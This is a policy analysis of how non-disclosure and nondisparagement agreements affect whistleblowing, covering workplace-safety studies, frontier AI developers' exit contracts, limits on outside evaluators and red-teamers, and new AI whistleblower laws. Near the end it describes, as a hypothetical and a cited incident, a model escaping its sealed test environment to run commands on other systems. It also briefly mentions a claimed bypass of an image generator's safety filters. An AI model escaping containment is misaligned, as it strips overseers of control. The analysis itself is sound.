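*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang, 2025) is the only study that traces the effects of a change in contract law through reports to a regulator to a fall in injuries. Workplaces in states that restricted NDAs had significantly more OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers. Inspectors also found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. Injuries then fell at the inspected sites.

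Injuries might have fallen at some of these sites anyway. Workers are most likely to complain after an unusually bad few months, and conditions then tend to improve whether or not an inspector visits. Better evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state safety agency chose some sites at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared more than 400 randomly inspected firms with similar firms that were not inspected, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute. Injuries fell at the inspected firms, and each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. Random inspections differ from inspections after a complaint, but the California results make it more likely that the inspections Cheng and colleagues studied prevented some injuries.

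The most troubling result is that injuries rose at the same companies' sites in other states. A company might have moved safety staff to the sites where workers had become freer to complain, or moved dangerous work away from those sites. Either would mean that a state law partly shifts danger to people in other states. A national law would leave companies fewer places to shift it to.

This also makes another encouraging study harder to interpret. deHaan and colleagues examined NDA laws that 13 states passed between 2018 and 2020. They compared each company's sites in those states with its sites elsewhere, and one test used only sites in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Injuries and safety violations fell in the states with the laws, and employers filled vacancies faster. deHaan and colleagues read this as a sign that employers improve conditions once job seekers can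 find out about them.

Comparing sites of the same company removes many differences between companies, but it is misleading if a law in one state affects the company's sites in another. Suppose a company has two factories with ten injuries a year each. After a law passes, injuries fall to 9 at the factory it covers and rise to 10.5 at the other. The company's total falls by only half an injury a year, but the comparison shows an improvement of 1.5. If Cheng and colleagues are right about injuries in other states, deHaan and colleagues have probably overstated the gain. Comparing the covered factories with those of companies that had no sites in any of the 13 states would avoid this problem.

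It is also surprising that these laws would reduce injuries, because most of the 13 states restricted NDAs mainly in cases of sexual harassment or discrimination. On paper, the laws did little for a worker who wanted to report an unguarded saw. Perhaps workers heard that NDAs were no longer enforceable and did not check the details, or employers loosened their standard contracts more than the laws required.

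The Glassdoor results raise some doubt about this explanation. When Sockin and colleagues used only states with weaker #MeToo laws as their comparison group, the estimated fall in ratings in California, New Jersey and Illinois was about as large as before. If the weaker laws had also made workers much more outspoken, the estimate should have shrunk. deHaan and colleagues could test this by estimating the effect on injuries separately for the three broad laws and the ten others. If the ten others reduced injuries just as much, something other than freer speech may be responsible.

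### When reviews replace reports

People who can complain in public may stop complaining to regulators. According to deHaan and colleagues, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025) found that OSHA made fewer whistleblower-driven inspections after workers posted reviews about safety on Glassdoor. The number of other inspections did not fall, and employers did not improve their safety measures.

The drop in complaints is unlikely to mean that employers fixed the problems after reading the reviews, because safety did not improve. Some workers may have felt that they had done their duty by posting a review, which might deter job applicants but doesn't require a company to fix a hazard such as an unguarded machine.

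This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who studied a change in the law, which can lead to more reviews and more complaints to OSHA, while Koenraadt and colleagues studied the reviews themselves. Together, the two studies suggest that a law does more for safety when it makes people willing to contact someone with the power to intervene. deHaan and colleagues cite Dube and Zhu, who found that negative reviews led companies to improve their social responsibility scores. Those scores depend partly on what companies say about themselves, so the injury results deserve more weight as evidence about hazards.

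### Retaliation, deportation and abusive lawsuits

An older natural experiment is better in several ways. American employers can normally dismiss workers without giving a reason, but from the 1970s courts in many states began to let employees sue if the dismissal offended public policy. This exception came to protect whistleblowers and workers who claimed compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared states before and after their courts adopted the exception, and found that it reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%.

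One state had the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because so many states adopted it at different times, a single scandal or pandemic is much less likely to explain the result. Injuries fell within a year, and employers complied better with safety rules. The effect was larger at unionised workplaces, where the threat of a claim was more credible.

The study cannot show how much of the gain came from whistleblowing. A compensation claim can raise an employer's insurance premium, so employers had a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody went to a regulator. But the study suggests that the possibility of a report can make a workplace safer before anyone files one.

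Johnson and colleagues found less consistent benefits from laws that state legislatures passed against the same kinds of retaliation. Employees could win punitive damages under the courts' exception, but many of the statutes carried much smaller penalties. Statutes with larger penalties reduced injuries more. The same may be true of NDA laws, in which case Washington's minimum of $10,000 in damages would be more effective than laws that only make a clause void.

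*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examines the reverse case, in which workers became more afraid to complain. As counties joined Secure Communities, a federal programme that used local arrests to identify people for deportation, complaints to safety regulators fell at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries rose. The paper concludes that employers let safety slip because workers were afraid to complain. No contract was involved, but the study supports the link between silence and injuries, which is the part of the argument that the NDA studies leave most uncertain.

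Some states also protect speakers from abusive lawsuits through anti-SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) laws. These laws let a person whom a company sues for speaking on a public matter ask a judge to dismiss the case early. A Maryland court used such a law to dismiss a Baltimore developer's $25 million suit against residents who opposed its plans. According to deHaan and colleagues, Böke and colleagues (2025) found that these laws led employees to make more credible negative disclosures about their workplaces. Employers filled vacancies faster only when the disclosures concerned less sensitive topics.

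Anti-SLAPP laws do not change the contract, so they cannot replace a carve-out. They could still help the scooter engineer, who hesitated to speak partly because even a void clause can lead to $40,000 in legal fees. An early dismissal would greatly reduce those fees.

### What the laws may have cost

The most worrying evidence of harm from these laws concerns the women many of them were meant to protect. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) used LinkedIn data from 2014 to 2022 to follow more than 50,000 venture-backed American startups. Startups in the 14 states that weakened NDAs hired about 8% fewer women a year than startups elsewhere.

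The fall in the hiring of women came mainly from junior roles and from small or male-dominated companies. The chance that a startup hired any women fell by nearly five percentage points over four years. Chen and colleagues think that startups saw a greater risk of a public harassment case and avoided it by hiring fewer of the people most likely to be harassed. That would be illegal discrimination, but it would be hard to prove for an applicant who never hears back.

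Chen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the fall in women's hiring happened because publicity about harassment made women less willing to work at startups. Google searches for "MeToo" in a state did not predict how many women its startups hired. The pay gap between men and women also did not narrow, though it might have if startups had been struggling to attract women. The same startups did not hire fewer women outside their headquarters states, which makes it less likely that a general problem at the companies, such as a shortage of money, caused the fall.

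Their test of the federal Speak Out Act is less convincing. In states without an earlier law, hiring of women fell by 14–15% after President Biden signed the act in December 2022. The act covers only NDAs signed before a dispute, so it restricts employers less than several of the state laws do, but its estimated effect is nearly twice as large. Mass layoffs at technology companies that winter may have affected startups differently from state to state.

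Startups in the affected states also promoted more women to management and lost more male managers. The men who left tended to move to jobs with lower pay and seniority, which suggests that some of them had been forced out. So the laws may have helped women already at these companies while making it harder for some other women to get hired. The startups were less likely to raise new venture capital.

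A law about technical hazards could have a similar side effect, though it would not give employers the same reason to avoid women. A scooter company worried about leaks might hire fewer test engineers or show test results to fewer of them. None of these studies measured whether employers respond this way.

The evidence from insider trading is more ambiguous. In *Workplace Harassment Risk, Non-disclosure Agreements, and Information Flow*, Friebel, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied insiders' legal, publicly reported trades in their own companies' shares. After states restricted NDAs in harassment cases, these trades became less frequent but more profitable, by about 0.014 to 0.028 percentage points a day. The companies' market value rose by about 3% relative to their assets.

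Friebel and colleagues see this as a benefit. They argue that staff who are less afraid of harassment talk to more colleagues, so useful information spreads through the company and insiders know more when they trade. Outside shareholders might object, since insiders can profit at their expense. The researchers could observe neither the harassment nor the conversations, so the explanation relies on a long chain of reasoning. A 3% rise in value is also a lot to expect from a law about harassment contracts.

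### Could something else explain the results?

The six studies of NDA laws look like a large body of evidence, but they rely on much the same events:

| Study | States with laws | What it measured | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockin and colleagues | 3 | Reviews, complaints | Published 2026 |
| Holstead and colleagues | 3 | News coverage | Working paper, 2025 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Several | Inspections, violations, injuries | Working paper, 2025 |
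| deHaan and colleagues | 13 | Injuries, hiring, turnover, profits | Early draft, 2026 |
| Friebel and colleagues | 13 | Insider trades, company value | Preliminary draft, 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 | Hiring, promotion, funding | Working paper, 2026 |

California's law is probably the most important one in all of these studies. If something else made California unusual after 2018, several of them could be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would prove little. The researchers also tested dozens of outcomes between them. At the usual threshold for significance, about one test in twenty will give a significant result when there is no real effect.

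Because only three states in the Glassdoor data had new laws, chance is a bigger problem than the number of reviews suggests. About two-thirds of the reviews from those states come from California. Sockin and colleagues checked their result by repeating the analysis 500 times, each time picking three states at random and treating them as if they had passed the laws. In 5% of the trials, the pretend laws seemed to lower ratings by more than the real ones had. The standard calculation puts the probability of a fluke below 1%, so the result is less secure than that calculation implies.

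When Sockin and colleagues studied the states separately, ratings fell clearly in California and Illinois but not in New Jersey, whose law was the narrowest of the three. This pattern offers some reassurance that the laws themselves mattered, although New Jersey also had the fewest reviews, so a real effect there would have been hard to detect.

The #MeToo movement alone probably did not cause the fall in ratings that followed the laws. Ratings in high-NDA industries in the three states also fell within three months of the first Weinstein story in October 2017, but that earlier fall had faded before the laws took effect.

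Publicity about the laws is harder to rule out. News stories about NDAs peaked in the year before the laws took effect, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of their main results to this coverage. News can make people report even when nobody's contract or legal rights have changed. OSHA issues a press release about a violation only when the penalty exceeds a certain amount, so Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, compared counties where OSHA had publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for a press release. They studied 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023 and found that whistleblower tips about other workplaces rose where there had been a press release.

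This is partly good news for lawmakers, because a government can publicise workers' rights cheaply. It also means an unpublicised change in the law may achieve less than these studies suggest. Most of the New Jersey workers Gough interviewed had not known about their state's law when they needed it.

COVID-19 is the most serious problem for the safety results. Illinois's law took effect less than three months before the pandemic closed workplaces, so almost all the evidence on its effects comes from an abnormal period. People working from home weren't exposed to hazards at their usual workplaces, and states closed workplaces for different lengths of time. Several states that restricted NDAs, including California and New York, also had strict closures. Comparing counties on either side of a state border helps account for differences in local outbreaks, but not for differences in state rules.

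California's law was in force for 14 months before the pandemic, so an analysis ending in February 2020 would best separate the law's effects from the pandemic's. It would be less precise, though, and might miss slow improvements in safety. Chen and colleagues repeated their hiring analysis without the pandemic period and found a similar effect.

The numbers may also change before publication. An earlier version of the startup paper by Chen and colleagues covered over 80,000 startups and reported a fall of 7%, while the current version covers over 50,000 and reports 8%. The average effects in the Glassdoor study changed just as little between 2022 and 2026, but the account of which firms were affected changed more. The Upjohn Institute reports that the published fall in ratings came mainly from firms that already had low ratings, while the 2022 draft mentioned more negative reviews for firms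 with above-average ratings. The average results are probably more reliable than claims about which firms they came from.

### From workplace injuries to rare hazards

Even if all these results are right, none of them concerns a danger like the scooter batteries. Workplace injuries are common, and the people at risk are often the ones who can report them. A warehouse worker who complains about a broken forklift may be protecting themselves from injury. The engineer who has seen a battery burn gains no such protection by warning customers, so removing the same legal risk could lead to fewer reports than it would for workplace hazards.

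Technical hazards are also often known to fewer people. Holstead and colleagues found that the increase in non-financial news came from companies with large workforces, where it is harder for an employer to identify who talked. If only four engineers saw a test result, the company can quickly find the source, and a ban on enforcing the NDA would still leave them exposed to less visible kinds of punishment. But people who are easy to identify also have the most to fear from a lawsuit, so a law they trusted might affect them more than it affected anonymous reviewers.

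The laws in these studies also left trade secret protections in place, and a company could try to argue that a battery test is a trade secret. Glassdoor's review form asks people not to post trade secrets or confidential information. The extra speech researchers measured was therefore mostly about how employers treated people, which anyone can describe without revealing a design or a test result.

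Some of the worst hazards are legal. Holstead and colleagues recall Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who tried in the 1990s to tell the public about the health risks of cigarettes. The company sued him under his NDAs, and CBS held back an interview he had recorded for *60 Minutes*. Cigarettes were legal to sell, so a law that only lets workers discuss unlawful acts at work might not have helped him unless he could show that the company had otherwise broken the law.

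Rare hazards are hard to study with these methods even when data exist. Suppose companies in one state recall 40 dangerous products a year. The total would typically vary by about six from year to year through chance alone, so if a law led to four more recalls a year, its effect would be almost impossible to detect. Pooling many states and years would help, as it did for Johnson and colleagues. Researchers could also count reports to regulators, which are far more numerous than recalls. For instance, the FDA publishes individual reports of problems with medical devices, and researchers could check whether more of them came from manufacturers' own staff after a state restricted NDAs, though nobody seems to have done this yet.

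## What is known of contracts at frontier AI developers

The comparisons in the previous section need many companies and many events, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Almost everything outsiders know about these companies' contracts comes from documents leaked by employees, company statements made after the leaks, and accusations that nobody has tested in public.

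### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement is the best documented of these contracts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024) quotes her as writing that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then violated it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

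Piper then published the documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time. After one former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI sent new papers in which it threatened to exclude the employee from future company-run share sales, which are occasional and are the main way to turn equity in a private company into cash.

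*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. Signers promised to make no disparaging statement "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and to accept liability for all damages from a breach. The post estimates from a list of former staff that more than 500 people may have signed, but several people on the list replied that they never had.

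In the earlier model of a worker's choice, a worker who speaks forfeits some pay. OpenAI's threat applied sooner, because employees could lose their equity just for refusing to promise silence, even if they had nothing critical to say yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused anyway. *The New York Times* put his equity at about $1.7 million.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But he had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. People do sign papers they haven't read, so Altman's signature does not prove that he was lying. The signed documents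 do show that the threat was part of OpenAI's formal structure, unlike the leftover templates in some of the SEC's cases.

OpenAI soon dropped nondisparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations unless the obligations were mutual. Some emails released people from the nondisparagement clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". One former employee, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that the email ended their nondisparagement obligation but not their confidentiality obligation, and so did not discuss the release publicly until OpenAI gave permission.

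The LessWrong post asked former staff to state publicly if they were free to speak, so that the silence of the rest would be more informative. This is the unravelling argument from the theory section, but little unravelling happened. Only five people had publicly reported being released when the post appeared. Piper replied that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released nearly everyone, because she had heard from many former employees who had not spoken publicly about their release. She thought most people would not choose to make a public statement.

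The threat to equity may also have mattered less to some signers than it seems. One former employee, who had since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that financial penalties had never influenced their decisions. They had wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They also thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements suppressed more safety criticism than nondisparagement clauses did, since confidentiality agreements cover anything a person learned at the company. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the nondisparagement clause, which caused the scandal, was not the main restriction on hazard information.

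### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to a letter the newspaper obtained, the agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and the nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

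If the letter's allegations are true, OpenAI used the same kinds of terms for which the SEC fined KBR and Foot Locker. The complaint is confidential, and the exit papers Vox published are only some of the agreements the complaint concerned.

Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had given the letter to the newspaper, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of OpenAI's current agreements and for the number of employees who had sought permission to contact federal authorities. Grassley later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency rarely says when it has closed an investigation, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence that the agreements were lawful.

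### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing its former staff, a group of AI workers published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes. Six of the eleven signed anonymously. The letter argued that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It asked AI companies to commit to four things:

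1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns about risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
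4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Granting the first request would void a clause like OpenAI's, but it would not help the scooter engineer from earlier sections, who learned of the battery fires from a confidential test. That engineer would need the second request granted to reach a regulator safely, or the fourth to warn the public.

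The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves whether the other processes had failed. An employee who misjudged this could publish a method for making a model do something dangerous. The signatories tried to limit that risk by making publication a last resort, and said staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. No frontier AI developer seems to have adopted all four requests in full.

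Platformer observed that the signatories gave few details of what had alarmed them. Confidentiality agreements would explain this, but so would general worries not based on any particular incident. Outsiders could not tell from the letter which explanation was right.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A public dispute over Google DeepMind's clause began more than two years later. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli government and the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with a wave of AI researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

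Liguori's contract barred her for life from criticising Google, and she criticised it anyway. She had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but said the risk of "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *The Washington Post* examined a contract and interviewed two employees for an article on 3 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause and that nobody has disclosed how many people it binds. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) quotes one employee who told the *Post* that even if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee was guessing at the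 company's motive, but the remark is good evidence of how the clause felt to someone who had signed it.

A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires, so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave the company. Existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns.

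Staff wanted the old contracts rewritten too, and they were right not to settle for the executive's assurance, because a later executive could reverse it and it did not cover current staff. D. E. Shaw's email to its staff was a similar half-measure. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December Google was looking to amend the existing contracts. Steinhorn interviewed Liguori and two employees who support a union at the London office, but does not quote Google on the plan.

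Liguori also told Steinhorn that her research had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. That may be true today, but OpenAI's old agreement, which was also for life, was harsher because it put the signer's equity at risk.

Much of what Liguori criticised was already public. Journalists had published leaked documents about Google's Israeli cloud contract in 2022 and 2025, and the Pentagon agreement had been in the news since April. She added an insider's account of how Google handled objections. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she claimed that staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company about possible human rights violations. On the published facts, the nondisparagement clause bound her, rather than any NDA.

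Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a DeepMind engineer who reasonably believed that a model endangered people's safety could report this to a suitable regulator despite the clause. An engineer who thought a lawful military contract was immoral would have a much weaker claim to protection.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some departing employees had signed nondisparagement clauses, but said the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since June, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

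In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its document on managing dangerous capabilities. Any future nondisparagement clause would let signers raise safety concerns and would not be secret. This is better than OpenAI's release emails because it covers future contracts as well as old ones. However, it leaves employees' confidentiality duties in place, and Anthropic did not say how many people had signed the earlier agreements.

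Microsoft announced in 2022 that its American settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a wage violation. Like most of the #MeToo laws, the change did not cover disclosures about dangerous products.

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw its image generator, DALL-E 3, which Microsoft also used. He believed he had found a way around its safety filters. Jones says that Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and that he did. About seven weeks later, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI both said that his technique did not get past their safety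 systems.

xAI has disclosed the least of the three. Its 2025 risk management framework says that employees have protections for taking concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. "Imminent" is a demanding condition, since the most useful warnings often come well before a danger is imminent. In February 2025 an xAI employee, Benjamin De Kraker, resigned after posting a ranking that placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 model below some competitors. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because it treated the model's existence as confidential, although Elon Musk had already discussed it in public.

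### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Several former OpenAI employees doubted that the company would ever enforce its nondisparagement clause. One commented on the LessWrong post that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be "totally against OpenAI's interests". But Meta enforced such a clause in March 2025, which suggests that a large technology company may do so despite the publicity.

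Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a separation agreement with a nondisparagement clause in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, accused executives of harassment, of courting the Chinese government and of ignoring harm to users. The day after it came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and disparaging the company. He did not decide whether her claims were true, which the clause did not require him to do. Meta called the book false and defamatory. Her agreement set damages of $50,000 for each violation, but Meta said in September 2025 that she had not yet had to pay anything.

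The order did not bind her publisher, and the book sold about 60,000 copies in its first week. In April she testified before a Senate subcommittee. The clause therefore failed to hide her allegations and may have drawn attention to them, but she had already finished the book and had a publisher. A departing engineer who hears about owing $50,000 a statement is likely to be deterred from speaking.

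Wynn-Williams did not work on Meta's frontier models, and Meta has not published the exit agreements of those who do. The case is therefore evidence of how the company will use such a clause, but not of how many AI researchers have one.

| Developer | Shown by documents or the company's own statements | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Secret lifetime nondisparagement clause backed by a threat to equity; widely released in 2024 | Whether other agreements impeded reports to the SEC |
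| Google DeepMind | Lifetime clause in British contracts; limited to the period of employment for new hires | How many people it binds; whether Google will amend old contracts |
| Anthropic | Clauses in some past exit agreements; a promise not to enforce them over safety concerns | How many people signed |
| Microsoft | No secrecy about harassment and similar conduct in American exit agreements | Why its lawyers wanted Jones's letter deleted |
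| xAI | A statement that staff may report imminent threats to agencies | The wording of its contracts |
| Meta | Enforcement against a former policy executive | Whether its AI researchers sign similar clauses |

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can test a model without signing an employee contract, but they usually need the developer's permission to test it before release, and developers attach conditions to that permission.

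METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 is unusually open about these terms. METR tested the model under an NDA, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". METR said this was not true of its other published reports. The arrangement resembles a drug company's right to approve a manuscript, but medical journals seldom tell readers about that right. The public cannot see what, if anything, OpenAI asked METR to change.

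Red-teamers, the individual experts whom companies hire to attack their models, face similar limits. When OpenAI set up a network of red-teamers in 2023, it said that joining would not stop members from publishing their own research, but that particular projects were often subject to NDAs or would stay confidential indefinitely.

Researchers can use a public product without signing an NDA, but they have to accept its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety measures, which researchers have to try to do to test whether those measures work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages this research, and asked companies to promise not to punish it when done in good faith. OpenAI says it welcomes publications about its models' weaknesses, but researchers still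 have to guess which experiments it will consider legitimate.

Evaluators also depend on developers for future chances to test models, and a developer can become less willing to collaborate without breaking any promise. The METR employee who commented on OpenAI's agreements listed this kind of informal power as a major reason for holding back criticism, along with the wish to remain a neutral expert. Hospitals depend on their software vendors in a similar way.

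Some evaluators may also have signed exit agreements when they left AI developers. The LessWrong post listed former OpenAI employees who had moved to government AI safety institutes and testing organisations, although several turned out never to have signed. One commenter answered that most of these jobs did not involve criticising particular companies. That is a fair point about their daily work, but an official who has secretly promised never to disparage a company should not judge whether its model is safe. Readers of the official's reports would not know to allow for the promise.

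### The companies' reasons

AI developers have valuable secrets. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the model without paying to train it. Methods are valuable too, and an engineer can explain the idea behind a better training technique to a competitor in a single conversation. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

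Some hazard information is also dangerous itself. If an evaluator publishes a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the model. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing after an agreed delay. The delay may need to be longer for an AI model, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

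Both reasons justify NDAs but not a lifetime ban on criticism, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing any weights or prompts. Two commenters on the LessWrong post made a similar distinction. One supported contracts that stop technical advances from spreading but opposed any that forbid criticism of AI companies.

The reasons also don't justify an NDA that keeps a dangerous prompt from a regulator, or from the safety team at another company whose model may have the same weakness.

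### Has a clause hidden a hazard?

Nobody has publicly shown that a specific AI hazard stayed hidden because of a contract clause. Three incidents come close.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had done so without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the tests had used OpenAI's model. The public therefore learned of the bypassed safety check about a year and a half late, from someone who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. That fits the idea that the agreement silenced others who knew, but no colleague has said that it kept them quiet about India, and Kokotajlo himself said nothing in public while he worked at OpenAI, before anyone offered him the agreement.

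In the second incident, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details about its technology. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and had no known link to a foreign government. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. By then, hundreds of employees had known about it for about fifteen months. Their confidentiality agreements probably helped keep it secret, although many employees may have agreed with the executives that it was minor.

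In Jones's case, Microsoft's intervention clearly delayed a public warning. But Microsoft never said publicly which rule or contract term he had broken, and an employee may obey the legal department just to keep a job. The two companies also dispute that his technique worked, so it is unclear whether there was a hazard.

In all three cases, as in the older case histories, someone eventually spoke. But in several of the older cases, such as Olivieri's, an inquiry or a lawsuit also revealed the contracts and correspondence. No inquiry has yet done this for an AI developer, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that none exists.

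OpenAI's release of its former staff from nondisparagement terms offers a partial test of whether those terms had kept them quiet. Hundreds of people became free to criticise the company at about the same time, and a researcher could count how many spoke publicly about its safety before and after May 2024. Employees who had left without signing would make a natural comparison group, because the scandal gave them the same new reasons to be angry. The Right to Warn letter came out so soon after the release that it looks like an effect. However, OpenAI did not cancel the NDAs, so a count of public statements would miss anything they still covered.

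## What AI law now says about such contracts

OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clauses under public pressure, before any law dealt specifically with AI developers' contracts. California, Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws restricting what those contracts may forbid, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower law to AI. New York left contracts out of its AI law. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules.

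One example shows how much the laws differ. Suppose that an engineer at a large developer tests new models in a sealed computer environment. A model escapes and runs commands on another of the company's machines for an hour before staff stop it. It hurts nobody and reaches no outside system, and the company has not clearly broken any law. Managers call it a bug and continue testing. The engineer wants to tell a government agency but has signed an NDA that covers all non-public information about models and tests, with no exceptions.

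In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government.

| Law | Who may speak | Which dangers | To whom | Contrary clause | Speaker's remedy |
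|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Employees who handle serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Illegal to make or enforce | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | None; a general state law covers retaliation |
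| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027) | "Covered employees" | As in California, plus smaller dangers through an older law | As in California, plus a state agency | Illegal to make or enforce | Retaliation claim under the older law |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (October 2026) | Employees; for dangers, only safety staff | Breaches of law; some catastrophic risks | Not specified for dangers | Illegal if it allows punishment | The state can sue |
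| EU whistleblower directive (AI Act breaches, August 2026) | Workers, contractors, former staff | Actual or likely breaches | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Cannot remove the right to report | Immunity from liability; national remedies |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff | Danger to anyone's health or safety; breaches of law | Employer, listed regulators, others on stricter terms | Void | Compensation from a tribunal |
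| US, S. 1792 (bill only) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Poor responses to serious dangers; breaches of federal law; security gaps | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Cannot waive the bill's rights | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also limits NDAs signed before 2026.

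SB 53 forbids a contract that "prevents" a report. The nuclear industry's rule also forbids agreements that "discourage" reports, and the SEC's rule forbids any action to "impede" them. A company could argue that SB 53 allows a contract requiring the engineer to notify the company before going to the attorney general, because the contract would not literally prevent the report. It could make the same argument about a clause threatening the engineer's equity, although actually taking the equity would probably count as retaliation, which the act also forbids.

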